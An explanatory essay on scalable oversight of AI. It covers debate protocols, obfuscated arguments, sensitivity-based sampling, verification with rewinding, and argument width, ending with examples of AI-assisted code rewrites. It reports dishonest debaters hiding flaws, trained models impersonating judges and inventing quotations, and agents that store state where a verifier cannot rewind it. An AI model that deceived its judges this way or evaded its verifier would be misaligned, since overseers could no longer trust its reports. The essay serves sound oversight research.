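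This reply therefore holds when the judge has good reason to expect that the debaters would find any flaw, as with the short proof of a primality test. It fails for long arguments on unfamiliar subjects, where people most need help.

### Whether trained models do this

Critics can also fairly call the examples artificial. The logical construction proves that obfuscated arguments exist, but the only evidence that people can make convincing ones is a few trees about physics puzzles. Barnes said in reply to a comment that nobody had systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. She told Filan that the team had looked over its own examples and found them plausible, but that others should not necessarily be convinced.

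Research plans nevertheless treat the problem as central. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) calls it the main way debate could fail to reach the same verdict as a full examination. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the honest opponent as reduced to random guessing. UK AISI's *Benchmark Design and Evaluation* includes in its open tasks a dataset of debate questions on which a dishonest system could use the strategy successfully.

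Experiments with trained models have so far run into other failures. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained models with one to eight billion parameters in prover-estimator debate about long reading passages. The prover often broke a claim into subclaims that had little to do with it. The estimator often gave probabilities close to 50%, and its accuracy stayed around 60%. Guan and Hou kept the debate trees shallow and did not measure obfuscation, so their result is evidence about how hard training is, not about hidden flaws.

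In the larger experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the models found easier ways to win, such as impersonating the judge and inventing quotations, neither of which relies on a flaw that is hard to find.

One of their side experiments did produce something resembling the effect of obfuscation. Bob learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones when he was rewarded for classifying them correctly, but he improved only slowly when he was rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth. A critic that knows a solution is wrong but cannot show it would behave this way. So would a critic facing a stubborn or erratic judge, which is the explanation Kenton and colleagues suggest.

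To separate the two, an experiment would have to record whether Bob could point to the faulty step in the debates he lost. Competition mathematics may be a poor place to look, since its solutions are short enough for a capable critic to read in full. The absence of obfuscation so far is also weak evidence that it won't appear with better judges. Training puts little pressure on a model to learn a subtler method while it can win with capital letters and invented quotations, but that pressure will increase once those tricks stop working.

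## How much the conclusion depends on any single claim

Random checks can expose a long false argument only if reaching its conclusion requires many false claims. Sensitivity, written ρ, measures how far this holds for a single step, in which q subclaims settle one claim.

Suppose Alice has answered every subclaim. An overturning set is a set of subclaims that would overturn her conclusion if she were wrong about all of them. Now suppose a liar has to give wrong answers to every subclaim in some overturning set, and an inspector can check one subclaim. The liar picks her set at random, so that no single answer is wrong very often. The inspector also picks at random, favouring the subclaims that matter most. If both play as well as possible, the inspector finds a wrong answer with probability 1/ρ.

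The exact definition is a linear program, which means finding the best weights under simple constraints. It has two equivalent forms:

- For the liar, give each overturning set a weight of zero or more, so that the sets containing any one subclaim have a total weight of at most 1. The largest possible total over all the sets is ρ.
- For the inspector, give each subclaim a weight of zero or more, so that every overturning set has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest possible total over all the subclaims is also ρ.

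The two forms are duals of each other, so their totals are equal by a standard theorem. Complexity theorists call this shared total, ρ, fractional block sensitivity. Dividing the inspector's weights by ρ gives the probability with which he should check each subclaim.

If a conclusion requires all q subclaims to be true, a single wrong answer overturns it. The inspector must give every subclaim a weight of 1, so ρ = q. With 100 subclaims, he finds a single lie one time in a hundred.

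A majority vote is much less sensitive. Suppose 12 studies have tested a drug, 8 of them favour it, and the conclusion needs at least 7. For the conclusion to be wrong, Alice has to be wrong about at least two of the eight, so a weight of ½ on each is enough, and ρ = 4. For a large vote with a share s in favour, ρ = s/(s − ½), which gives 4 when s is two thirds. ρ is much larger when the vote is close. If 50 of 99 studies are in favour, one wrong answer overturns the result and ρ is 50.

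Sensitivity also depends on which answer Alice defends. If she says that not all of 100 requirements are met, she must name at least one that fails. The inspector checks that one, and ρ is 1. Confirming that every requirement is met takes much more work than confirming a fault that somebody has already located.

### Prover-estimator debate

In ordinary debate, Bob has to point to the flaw in Alice's argument. In prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2025, Bob only estimates how likely each claim is to be true, and Alice has to find fault with his estimates.

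1. Alice answers the main question, and Bob gives the probability that the true answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's number is too high, too low or about right. She also splits the claim into q subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every possible combination of answers to the subclaims. A trusted random draw selects one combination, and the agreed rule turns it into a verdict on the claim.
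4. Alice gains if the verdict differs from Bob's earlier number in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
5. Alice picks one subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat for it. At the bottom of the tree, the judge's answer replaces the random draw.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. The stakes grow by a factor of ρ at each level and reach one point when the judge answers. Alice also earns 1/ρ^(d+1) at the start if a draw from Bob's first probability matches her answer.

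The drug studies show how this protects an honest Alice. With one level of splitting and ρ = 4, the stakes are 1/16 at the start, 1/4 after the split and 1 at the end. Alice truthfully says that most of the 12 studies favour the drug, and Bob dishonestly gives this zero probability. Alice misses out on 1/16 and says his number is too low. If Bob then estimates the studies honestly, every draw shows a majority in favour, which contradicts his zero, and he loses 1/4. If he keeps lying, every draw must get at least two of the eight favourable studies wrong, so his estimate for at least one of them must be off by 25% or more. Alice picks that study, the judge confirms that it favours the drug, and Bob loses at least 1/4. In both cases, Bob loses at least four times the 1/16 he denied Alice.

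The same holds in deeper trees. When Bob spreads an error over the subclaims, the error shrinks by a factor of at most ρ while the stakes grow by a factor of ρ, so he gains nothing by waiting to tell the truth.

Now suppose Alice is lying and has an obfuscated argument. All 100 of her subclaims must hold, but exactly one is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives the conclusion a probability of zero and says that exactly one subclaim is false, with each equally likely, so he gives each subclaim a 99% chance of being true. These estimates are consistent because one false subclaim is enough to break the argument. Alice has to pick a subclaim and dispute his 99%. If she says it is too low, she gains 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the other, so her average gain is zero. She can profit only if she knows more about the flaw's location than Bob's estimates reflect, so Bob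 does not need to find the flaw.

Bob has to estimate the probabilities of combinations of subclaims because their separate probabilities are not enough. If each of the 100 subclaims independently had a 99% chance of being true, all of them would be true in 37% of draws, which contradicts Bob's estimate of zero.

These estimates would also defeat an honest Alice whose 100 subclaims were all true, because Bob would be off by only 1% on each. The protocol therefore accepts only ρ-stable arguments, meaning that if each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ·ε. This is equivalent to a sensitivity of at most ρ. Stability matters only for completeness, because an unstable argument can make an honest Alice lose but doesn't help a dishonest one.

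The original definition of stability contained a mistake that invalidated the main theorem. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed it, and the corrected version appeared in July 2026. The mistaken definition used conditional probabilities, the chance that a subclaim is false given the answers to others. The new one uses each subclaim's overall probability, which Alice can dispute. In the obfuscated argument, each subclaim has a 1% overall chance of being false, but if the first 99 are true, the last one is certainly false.

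### What the estimates cost

Bob's estimates have to be good enough that Alice cannot tell them from the truth. The theorem guarantees some Bob can limit the average reward of an Alice who is always wrong to η. This Bob is a circuit of size about q·2^(3q)·n·d²/η², where n is the length of the question in bits and any gate may be a call to Alice. An honest Alice receives a reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), so η has to be smaller than that for honesty to earn her more than always being wrong.

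For ρ = 4 and d = 10, that reward is 1/4^11, or about one part in four million, and 1/η² is at least 1.8·10^13. With q = 12, as in the drug example, and a question of 1,000 bits, the circuit needs about 10^30 gates, although the whole tree has only 62 billion leaves. The formula leaves out a constant factor, but no ordinary constant would make up the difference. For 100 subclaims, the circuit needs about 10^110 gates. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat q as a constant, so the number of gates grows only polynomially with the length of the question, but the constant multiplying that polynomial is enormous even for modest trees.

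Their theorem about trained debaters is also demanding. Under it, Alice will be right with probability above 1 − 5ε once training has settled, meaning that neither debater can gain much by changing strategy. Guaranteeing 95% accuracy requires an ε of 1%, which makes the circuit in the example 10,000 times larger. For all but about two in every billion questions, Alice must also have stable decompositions with subclaims she can answer.

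The proof also doesn't give a practical way to construct this Bob. It starts with arbitrary probabilities and repeatedly corrects them wherever Alice could detect a difference from the truth. Each correction uses the true answers, so nobody can run the procedure. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists for any fixed Alice, but training would have to find him. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice.

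Their example of a large code change suggests what a stable argument looks like in practice. A reviewer can often guess where bugs are likely without finding any. Alice would answer with enough tests to show that the code probably works, even if the reviewer doubts each one a little.

### Sampling without estimates

In October 2026 Li and colleagues removed the estimates. In their protocol, Alice splits the claim and answers every subclaim, and these answers must yield her original conclusion under the agreed rule. Bob works out the inspector's weights. If they add up to more than the agreed limit on ρ, Alice loses. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and the debate continues from there. The judge decides the final subclaim.

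If Alice's main answer is false, Bob catches her with probability at least 1/ρ^d. The proof follows a false answer down the tree:

- Compare Alice's answers to the subclaims with the true ones. At least one must be wrong, because the rule would otherwise have produced the true conclusion.
- Correcting all the wrong answers would change the conclusion, so they form an overturning set.
- Bob's weights give every overturning set at least 1 out of a total of at most ρ. He therefore picks a wrong answer with probability at least 1/ρ, without knowing which answers are wrong.
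- The debate now continues from another false answer, and the same reasoning applies at the next level.

After d levels, the chance that Alice is still defending a false answer, or has already lost, is at least 1/ρ^d. The judge's answer then exposes her. Repeating the whole debate makes it very likely that Bob catches her at least once.

This guarantee is stronger than that of prover-estimator debate because it covers each individual question rather than an average over many, and because Bob's strategy works whatever Alice does. Bob also needs no expertise. When the rule is simple, an ordinary program with a source of random numbers could play his part, so the protocol doesn't depend on a second AI system being honest.

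### Why the judge cannot ask much less

No other protocol can work with substantially fewer questions under the same assumptions. To prove this, Li and colleagues treat Bob and the judge as a single honest checker who sees the whole tree and may ask m questions about its leaves, choosing each based on the earlier answers.

Suppose the conclusion is true and the sensitivity at every split is at least ρ. The liar's weights at the different levels then combine to give a random overturning set of leaves, which includes each leaf with probability at most 1/ρ^d. The checker's m questions hit this random set with probability at most m/ρ^d, so they hit some particular overturning set with at most that probability. Changing the answers in that set would make the conclusion false, but the checker would notice only if it asked about one of them. To be right two thirds of the time in both situations,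 it needs at least ρ^d/3 questions.

The proof assumes that every leaf contains a different question. If all the leaves contained the same one, a single answer would settle the whole tree. The proof also treats human judgement as a black box, so knowing some answers reveals nothing about the others. In practice, answers are often related. If 40 test results all depend on one library function, answering a question about that function might settle all 40.

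The bound counts Bob's questions as well as the judge's. If Bob could accurately predict the judge's answers, computation would replace most of the human work, but the total number of questions would be the same. The theorem is also about a given tree, and another decomposition of the same claim might be less sensitive.

### Computing the weights

The inspector's linear program has one weight for each subclaim and one constraint for each overturning set. With 100 subclaims there can be up to about 10^30 such sets, so Bob cannot list them all. Li and colleagues assume that the agreed rule is simple and do not give a running time for large q.

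How hard it is to find ρ depends on the rule. For a majority vote, Bob only has to count. If k subclaims are in favour and at least m of them would have to be wrong to overturn the conclusion, he gives each a weight of 1/m, and ρ is k/m. If some votes count more than others, he has to find the overturning set with the smallest total weight. This is a version of the knapsack problem, which is manageable when the votes have small whole-number values. For an arbitrary logical formula, finding ρ can be as hard as deciding whether any answers make the formula true, which is NP-hard.

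The proof works with any weights that give every overturning set a total of at least 1 and add up to no more than the limit, so Bob does not need the best possible weights. The parties could therefore agree in advance to use only rules with known weights. This would exclude some arguments with low sensitivity, but it would keep Bob's work small even with thousands of subclaims.

### The two trees for a million steps

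In the halving tree, each claim holds only if both halves hold. The sensitivity is 2 at each of 20 levels, so ρ^d is 2^20, which is also the number of leaves. A judge who wanted a 99% chance of catching a false argument would need about 4.8 million debates, more than the 2^20 judgements needed to check every leaf once.

Making the tree shallower doesn't help. If each claim splits into 100 subclaims, all of which must hold, and the tree has three levels of subclaims, ρ rises to 100 and ρ^d is still a million.

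The shallow tree is far cheaper to check if every claim rests on a strong majority of its subclaims.

| Share in favour at every level | ρ | ρ³ | Debates for a 99% chance of catching a lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2 | 8 | 35 |
| Three quarters | 3 | 27 | 123 |
| Two thirds | 4 | 64 | 293 |
| 60% | 6 | 216 | 993 |
| 51% | 51 | 132,651 | about 611,000 |

With two thirds in favour, 293 judgements at a minute each take about five hours, while checking every leaf would take eight working years. But this tree cannot work for a mathematical proof, because every step of a proof must hold.

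Many real arguments combine the two kinds of rule. The social-science paper might have to meet five requirements, each resting on two levels of two-thirds majorities. If the protocol sets a separate limit for each level, the sensitivities multiply to 5 × 4 × 4 = 80. The total sensitivity therefore stays small even with a few strict requirements, provided that flexible evidence supports each one.

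The theorem also assumes that people can tell whether a split is valid, and it does not count the work this takes. If Alice lists 100 published papers and says that 67 support a modelling assumption, random checks will test whether those 67 do, but they won't reveal that she left out 200 papers that contradict it. A list of five requirements that omits hidden subgroup searches would fail to catch the dishonest social scientist. The agreed rule has to reject incomplete lists, and somebody has to check that it does. If this took one extra judgement at each of the three levels, the five hours would become nearly 20.

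### Proofs from a single AI system

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) point out in *How to Avoid Debate* that debate requires two AI systems of equal ability, at least one of which argues for the truth. Their protocols use a single system, which has to prove its answer to a verifier. The verifier can ask the human judge a small number of questions.

The protocols work for robust computations. A computation is ε-robust if changing up to a fraction ε of the judge's answers never changes the result. If later questions depend on earlier answers, they are worked out again after each change. With a million judgements and ε = 1%, changing any 10,000 answers must leave the result the same. If the AI system reports a false result, more than 1% of the answers it used must be wrong, so random checks will soon find one.

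Robustness implies low sensitivity, but a conclusion can have low sensitivity without being robust. In an ε-robust computation, every overturning set contains more than a fraction ε of the answers, so equal weights are enough to show that ρ is at most 1/ε, as Li and colleagues note. If a conclusion depends entirely on one answer out of a million, ρ is 1 because the inspector knows which answer to check, even though changing that answer overturns the result.

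In the shallow tree with 67 of 100 subclaims in favour at each level, overturning the conclusion takes 17³ = 4,913 wrong leaves, or about 0.5% of the million. Uniform sampling finds one of them about once in 204 checks. Li and colleagues' sampling finds one about once in 61, because it never checks claims that Alice already concedes.

Chen and colleagues consider robustness natural because human judgement is unreliable, and suggest achieving it by taking the majority answer of several people. This protects against individual mistakes, but it doesn't make a conclusion robust if every part must be right. One of their examples is a legal contract in which every passage must be correct. If the contract has 1,000 passages with one judgement each, a single wrong answer (0.1%) can change the result. With five judgements per passage, three wrong answers on the same passage are enough, or 0.06% of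 the 5,000 judgements, so the contract is less robust by their measure.

Random checks alone don't prove that the AI system used the judge's answers correctly. In one of the protocols, the system first records every question and answer and sends the verifier a short cryptographic fingerprint of the record, so that it can't change any entry later. It then proves that the rest of the computation follows from the record. Finally, the verifier picks 2/ε entries at random and asks the judge those questions. If more than a fraction ε of the entries are wrong, the chance that the verifier picks none of the wrong ones is at most 14%.

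The fingerprint protects only against systems too weak to break the cryptography. Chen and colleagues also give a protocol that holds against unlimited computing power, but it needs more questions when judgements depend on earlier ones. In a literature review, for example, the verdict on one study may determine which question comes next, so a wrong early answer changes which later question is correct. The protocol therefore needs a separate proof for each level of dependent judgements, working backwards from the last. This multiplies the number of questions by the number of levels, apart from logarithmic factors. With 20 levels and ε = 1%, it needs roughly 2,000 questions, compared with 200 for the cryptographic version.

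This second protocol also requires more computation from the verifier's computer. Part of the computer's running time is proportional to ε times the total number of judgements, so for a fixed ε that part grows linearly with the size of the argument.

If the judge's answers followed a low-degree polynomial, the verifier would need to ask only one question, even without robustness. A database can be extended to such a polynomial, but human judgement probably can't, because the verifier's question would usually be an arithmetic mixture of real questions that has no meaning to a person.

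### Rewinding the AI system

*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) removes both the cryptography and the factor for dependent judgements by using the verifier's control of the computer that runs the AI system. The verifier can save the system's state, ask a question, restore the saved state and ask another. The system has no memory of the first question, so it cannot adapt its second answer to it. Debaters use separate copies in cross-examination for the same reason.

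The AI system first computes a complete, encoded record of its work but doesn't send it. To read an entry, the verifier returns the system to its state just after it finalized the record and requests that entry. By reading a few entries, the verifier can confirm that the record is consistent and check a random sample of the judge's answers.

| Protocol | Questions to the judge, for ε = 1% and 20 levels | Chance of accepting a false result | What it relies on |
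|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, without cryptography | Order of 2,000, times logarithmic factors | As small as desired, with more questions | One proof for each level |
| Chen and colleagues, with cryptography | 200 | At most 1/2 | Secure hash functions |
| Guan and colleagues | 180 | At most 1/3 | Complete control of the AI system's memory |

Repeating any of the protocols reduces the chance of error. The system's work in the rewinding protocol grows only linearly with the computation. The verifier has to process the full description of the computation once, but can reuse the result for other inputs.

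Cryptography is worth avoiding if possible. Guan and colleagues mention a new subexponential algorithm for the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm, a problem that much encryption relies on being hard. The algorithm's analysis assumes that the AI-made proofs against the Exponential Time Hypothesis are correct. The algorithm does not break the hash functions that Chen and colleagues use, but it makes long-standing cryptographic assumptions look less secure.

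The guarantee from rewinding fails if the AI system can store information anywhere that the verifier doesn't restore. A model answering questions in isolation is easy to rewind, but an agent that can write files, send messages or use the internet is much harder, because the verifier would have to restore everything the agent could have changed.

Guan and colleagues tested their protocol on handwritten digits. A small image classifier stood in for the judge. It guessed the digit from six non-zero pixels of an image and was right 59.4% of the time. The computation took many such views of one image and accepted a proposed digit if more than half the guesses agreed with it. The researchers used 50 images and increased the number of views from 256 to 2^26, or about 67 million.

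The verifier queried the classifier about 76 times, with medians between 74 and 80 at every size. Its chance of accepting a false result was at most about one in a trillion. At the largest size, it made 840,000 times fewer queries than a full evaluation. It also ran in about an eighth of the time, although the AI system's side of the protocol took about 60 times as long as a full evaluation.

The number of questions stayed constant because robustness stayed constant. The median ε was between 0.30 and 0.32 at every size, so about three in ten guesses had to change before the result changed. If ε is 0.31, about 77 random checks reduce the chance of missing every wrong answer to the level the test required. Meeting the same standard would take about 2,800 checks if ε were 0.01 and about 28,000 if it were 0.001.

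These computations were robust by design because each was a majority vote. The researchers also chose the first 50 images for which the smallest version of the vote accepted the correct digit and had an ε of at least 1/8. As they acknowledge, the verifier could have estimated the result of such a vote from about as many random views without any proof. The protocol is needed for computations that process the answers further or use them to choose later questions, and the test included none.

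The researchers also calculated ε exactly for each image, but this required knowing how all of the views had voted, and a judge who had all those answers would not need a proof. In Li and colleagues' protocol, Bob can calculate ρ from the answers Alice states, and a false conclusion is still likely to be caught if she tries to exceed the limit. The single-system protocols have no such check on ε. If the verifier assumes ε is 10% when it is actually 0.1%, it might make only 18 checks, and a false result that depends on just over 0.1% of the answers would pass about 98% of the time.

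## Dependency width and how many claims must be considered together

Random checks assess one claim at a time, so they miss faults that appear only when someone considers several claims together. The effort needed to find such faults depends on dependency width, the number of earlier claims a checker must keep in mind at once. Dependency width differs from the branching number q, which counts the premises of a single step, and either can be large while the other is small.

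Number pyramids from primary school have a small q and a large width. A child writes a row of numbers, puts the sum of each neighbouring pair in the row above, and continues until there is one number at the top. Every step has two premises, so q is 2. With 1,414 numbers in the bottom row, the pyramid contains about a million numbers. Someone who checks it with a notepad must at some point have 1,415 of them written down at once, whatever order she works in.

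By contrast, a national vote total from 1,000 polling stations has a q of 1,000 but a small width, because the checker can add one station at a time and keep only the running total and the next figure. Whether ten medicines are safe together may depend on any combination of them, so a running total wouldn't work. When a step can't be checked piece by piece, the width is at least q.

### Pebbling

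Computer scientists measure the size of the notepad with a pebble game. A player may put a pebble on a starting claim at any time, put one on any other claim when all its premises have pebbles, and remove any pebble. The player tries to get a pebble onto the conclusion while using as few pebbles at once as possible.

| Argument | Premises per step | Pebbles needed |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of a million doublings | 1 | 2 |
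| Halving tree with 20 levels | 2 | 22 |
| Number pyramid on a row of 1,414 | 2 | 1,415 |
| Worst case for a million steps | 2 | on the order of 50,000 |

Stephen Cook worked out the figure for pyramids in the 1970s. The last row comes from two 1977 results. John Hopcroft, Wolfgang Paul and Leslie Valiant proved that an argument of n steps, each with a bounded number of premises, never needs more than about n/log n pebbles, and Paul, Robert Tarjan and James Celoni found arguments that need that many. Using fewer pebbles can mean deriving the same result repeatedly, which may take far longer than the original argument.

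These figures apply to the steps as written. Another argument for the same conclusion may be narrower, if somebody can find it. For example, the top of a number pyramid is also a weighted sum of its bottom row, and an argument that uses this fact needs to keep track of only a running total and the current weight.

### Treewidth and pathwidth

In many problems, claims constrain each other in both directions. Treewidth and pathwidth measure width in such cases, using a graph with a point for each claim and a line between any two claims that somebody has to judge together.

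Suppose two thermometers hang side by side for three days. The first gives daily readings A, B and C, and the second gives D, E and F. Each reading should be close to the same thermometer's reading the day before and to the other thermometer's reading that day. Drawing a line between each pair of readings that should be close makes a ladder, with rails A–B–C and D–E–F and rungs A–D, B–E and C–F.

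A checker can cover the ladder with four overlapping groups, called bags: {A, B, D}, {B, D, E}, {B, C, E} and {C, E, F}. They follow three rules:

- Every claim is in at least one bag.
- For every line, some bag contains both ends.
- The bags that contain any given claim are connected, so a claim that has left the checker's view never comes back.

The width of such an arrangement is the size of its largest bag minus one, so the width here is 2. Treewidth is the smallest width of any arrangement, including those whose bags branch like a tree. Pathwidth is the smallest width possible when the bags must form a single line, as they do here. The halving tree has a treewidth of 1 but a pathwidth of 10, because someone working along a line has to remember several unfinished branches.

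If a million thermometers are arranged as a ladder with half a million rungs, and each reading should agree with its immediate neighbours, the treewidth is only 2. Arranging them in a 1,000 by 1,000 grid raises the treewidth to 1,000. Each reading in the grid still has at most four neighbours, so a checker who looked at any one spot would not see the difficulty.

### Checking bag by bag

Now suppose some thermometers gave faulty readings, and the question is whether any pattern of faults would explain the data. Each reading is either good or faulty, so there are eight possible patterns for A, B and D in the first bag. A computer lists them and crosses out those that don't fit. A appears in no later bag, so the computer only has to store which patterns for B and D survived. It then adds E, crosses out the patterns that don't fit, drops D, and continues this way through the last bag.

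Each bag needs at most eight lines, so a ladder of a million readings needs about eight million lines. Trying every pattern separately would mean checking 2^1,000,000 patterns. In general, a problem of width w takes about 2^(w+1) lines per bag, times the number of bags, so it is fixed-parameter tractable in w.

| Width | Lines per bag | Time for a million bags at a billion lines a second |
|---|---|---|
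| 2 | 8 | 8 milliseconds |
| 10 | 2,048 | 2 seconds |
| 20 | 2.1 million | 35 minutes |
| 30 | 2.1 billion | 25 days |
| 50 | 2.3 million billion | 71,000 years |

Small treewidth makes a very broad family of graph questions solvable in linear time. *An Experimental Study of the Treewidth of Real-World Graph Data (Extended Version)* (Maniu, Senellart and Jog, 2019) cites a proof that much weaker restrictions would not be enough. That proof assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so since October 2026 it no longer rules out the possibility that weaker restrictions are enough.

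### What width costs a judge

A million bags are far too many for a person to check, even if each is small, but debate can reduce the number. Some bag always splits the drawing into pieces that each contain at most half of the claims. Alice states what holds in that bag, Bob says which piece contains the error, and they repeat this on that piece. The bag is the short midpoint statement that halving needs, so width measures how long that statement has to be. For the ladder, the judge sees three claims in each of 20 rounds, or about 60 in total. For the square of thermometers, the first midpoint has 1,000 claims, and the judge sees about 3,000 over the whole debate.

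Cross-examination avoids this burden because the judge reads only one step and its q premises, regardless of the width. Width still matters when nobody can write out the whole argument, when Bob cannot find the error, or when the fault is in a combination of claims, each acceptable on its own.

Human working memory sets a low limit on how many claims a judge can consider together. George Miller estimated its capacity at seven items in 1956, but Nelson Cowan's 2001 review put it at about four "chunks" (familiar units), with a range of three to five. In *How Many Variables Can Humans Process?* (2005), Halford, Baker and colleagues tested something closer to a judge's task by asking people to interpret graphs in which the effect of each factor depended on the others. Accuracy fell when the number of interacting factors rose from three to four, and with five, people did no better than chance.

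A notepad lets a judge store hundreds of results, so the pebble count matters less to a person than these experiments might suggest. Writing things down helps less when the judge has to see how five claims interact. Experts can consider more claims together because they treat several facts as one familiar unit, but a judge who needs help from AI systems is often working outside their own field.

### Why the estimator needs a small branching number

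In prover-estimator debate, the computation needed for Bob's estimates includes a factor of q·2^(3q), so Brown-Cohen and colleagues require q to stay constant as questions get longer.

| Branching number q | Levels for a million leaves | q·2^(3q) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 128 |
| 4 | 10 | 16,384 |
| 10 | 6 | about 10^10 |
| 100 | 3 | about 10^92 |

Splitting every claim in two can make an argument more sensitive, because a small q leaves little room for the redundancy that makes a vote robust. In the example of 12 drug studies with 8 in favour, the flat vote has ρ = 4. Alice could instead claim that at least four of the first six studies and at least four of the last six are in favour, and split those claims in turn. Both halves must now hold, so ρ is 2 at each of four levels, and the total sensitivity rises from 4 to 16.

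It might be possible to prove a theorem with dependency width in the exponent instead of q, which would allow large votes when the subclaims' dependency graph is narrow. AISI lists as open whether any of the factors in Bob's cost can be removed, and notes that even basic probabilistic reasoning on a graph takes exponential time in general. For narrow graphs, though, the bag-by-bag method also works for probabilities. If 100 subclaims formed a chain in which each depended directly only on the one before, 99 tables of four numbers would describe all their joint probabilities, while listing every combination would take about 10^30 numbers.

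### Narrow and wide graphs in practice

The best-known positive result concerns computer programs. A control-flow graph has a point for each block of instructions and a line wherever execution can pass from one block to another. Mikkel Thorup proved in 1998 that this graph has a treewidth of at most 6 for structured programs, which have no "goto" command for jumping anywhere in the code. The bags come directly from the nesting of loops and conditions, so a compiler can analyse a procedure of any length while considering at most seven blocks at a time.

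The bound covers the order of execution within one procedure. It doesn't cover data that one procedure stores and another reads, which is where many difficult bugs occur. The bound also depends on the programming language. Java has no goto, but Gustedt, Mæhle and Telle showed in 2002 that programmers can still create arbitrarily large widths with its labelled "break" and "continue" statements.

Maniu and colleagues computed lower and upper bounds on the treewidth of 25 real networks of other kinds, allowing at least two weeks of computing time for each. They used bounds because finding the exact treewidth is NP-hard, and the largest graph that an earlier study had solved exactly had 40 points.

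| Network | Points | Treewidth at least | At most |
|---|---|---|---|
| US power grid | 4,941 | 10 | 18 |
| Royal family trees | 3,007 | 11 | 24 |
| California roads | 1,965,206 | 5 | 252 |
| Mathematicians and their advisers | 101,898 | 56 | 515 |
| Yeast proteins | 2,284 | 54 | 255 |
| Facebook friendships | 4,039 | 142 | 247 |
| Citations between physics papers | 34,546 | 469 | 9,498 |
| Wikipedia links | 252,335 | 1,007 | 19,876 |

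Only the power grid and the royal family trees are narrow enough for the running times in the table above to look promising. Roads and other infrastructure are narrow for their size, partly because few of them cross without meeting. The family trees are wider than true trees because cousins married each other. Social networks, web links and citations are far too wide. Maniu and colleagues also generated random networks of 10,000 points, and the width stayed low only up to an average of slightly more than one link per point. A few cross-references can therefore make an argument much wider.

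Many of these networks have a dense core surrounded by a tree-like fringe. In infrastructure networks, removing the fringe left a core as small as 10% of the original network. If arguments have the same shape, machines could check the fringe bag by bag, and people could focus their limited attention on the core.

Researchers in artificial intelligence also study graphs of arguments, in which a line means that one argument attacks another. A set of arguments is defensible if its members don't attack each other and together counterattack every attacker. Deciding whether a given argument belongs to any defensible set is NP-complete. Paul Dunne showed in 2007 that this and several harder questions can be answered in linear time when treewidth is bounded. His proof used a general theorem that leads to impractical programs, and Dvořák, Pichler and Woltran developed more practical bag-by-bag algorithms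 in 2012. These results don't show how often real disputes have small treewidth.

### The width of Lean's library

In formal mathematics, Lean records every dependency. Li, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Network Structure of Mathlib*, extracted 308,129 definitions and theorems from Lean's main library, with 8,436,366 dependencies between them. The longest chain of dependencies has only 84 links, so the library is shallow.

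Mathlib's dependency graph is not narrow, with a treewidth of at least 28. The treewidth itself was not computed, but this bound follows because a graph of treewidth k has at most k lines per point on average, and Mathlib has 27.4. The true figure is probably much higher, since the same calculation gives only 10 for Wikipedia, while better methods gave at least 1,007. Lean automatically inserts about three quarters of Mathlib's dependencies, such as the fact that whole numbers can be added. Without those, the calculation still gives at least 8.

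The library also illustrates the difference between q and width. Li, Peng and colleagues found that the number of premises in a proof stays bounded, which they attribute to the limits of human cognition, while the number of times a result can be reused has no such limit. The fact that everything equals itself has 69,580 direct uses. Many dependencies also cross subject boundaries. Half connect different top-level groups of names in the library, and only 9.6% stay within one file.

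Lean still checks all of this without difficulty, because no uncertainty about a theorem remains once the kernel has accepted it. The checker never has to work out which combination of 28 theorems might be true. Large width makes checking difficult when claims remain doubtful and doubt about one affects the others, as in empirical research.

Research projects that build on Mathlib have sparser internal dependency graphs. *TheoremGraph* (2026) compares 25 Lean libraries and reports that those outside Mathlib have about 7 internal dependencies per definition or theorem, because most of their dependencies point into Mathlib. One project on sphere packing has 1.2. Another on the same subject, from the AI company Math Inc., has 6.3 and is five times as large. Two projects are too few to show that AI systems write proofs with more internal dependencies, and one may simply be more complete, but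 it would be easy to repeat the count on more AI-written proofs.

### How engineers checked two large AI rewrites

Software is a harder test, because no kernel certifies that a large program does what its users want. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) lists Shopify, X and Discord among the companies that used AI systems to rewrite whole programs in 2026. Two other cases show different ways to limit how many things must be checked together.

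Bun is a program for running JavaScript outside a web browser. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner moved Bun from the language Zig to Rust with about 64 copies of Claude working at once. Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which owns it. The original had 535,496 lines of Zig, and the change he merged after 11 days added just over a million lines.

Nobody could have read that much in the time. Sumner read parts of it side by side with the original, but mostly checked that the process was catching mistakes:

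- Each of the 1,448 Zig files became one Rust file with nearly the same structure. Two AI reviewers compared each pair, so they rarely needed the rest of the program.
- Before the translation, Claude traced how long every stored piece of data had to stay in memory and wrote the answers in a table. A question about the whole program became one that a reviewer could look up.
- The old program was effectively a single unit. The new one has about 100 units, which Rust does not allow to depend on each other in a circle. Breaking the circles exposed about 16,000 compiler errors, which the copies of Claude fixed unit by unit.
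- Bun's existing tests were in TypeScript, so they worked on the new version unchanged. On Linux they made 1,386,826 checks, and the new version had to pass all of them.

Unlike the other measures, the tests helped by running the program and checking only its final output, so nobody had to consider the steps in between together. This works however wide the program is, but only for the inputs that somebody thought to try.

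Over about 14.5 weeks, GitHub replaced the software that runs its Copilot coding agent, part by part, with more than 800,000 lines of Rust. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that the engineers made the change in 128 pull requests, with automated tests and human review, and kept releasing new versions throughout. An interface between the two languages let old and new parts run together, so a reviewer could assume that most of the program still worked and look at one replaced part and its connections.

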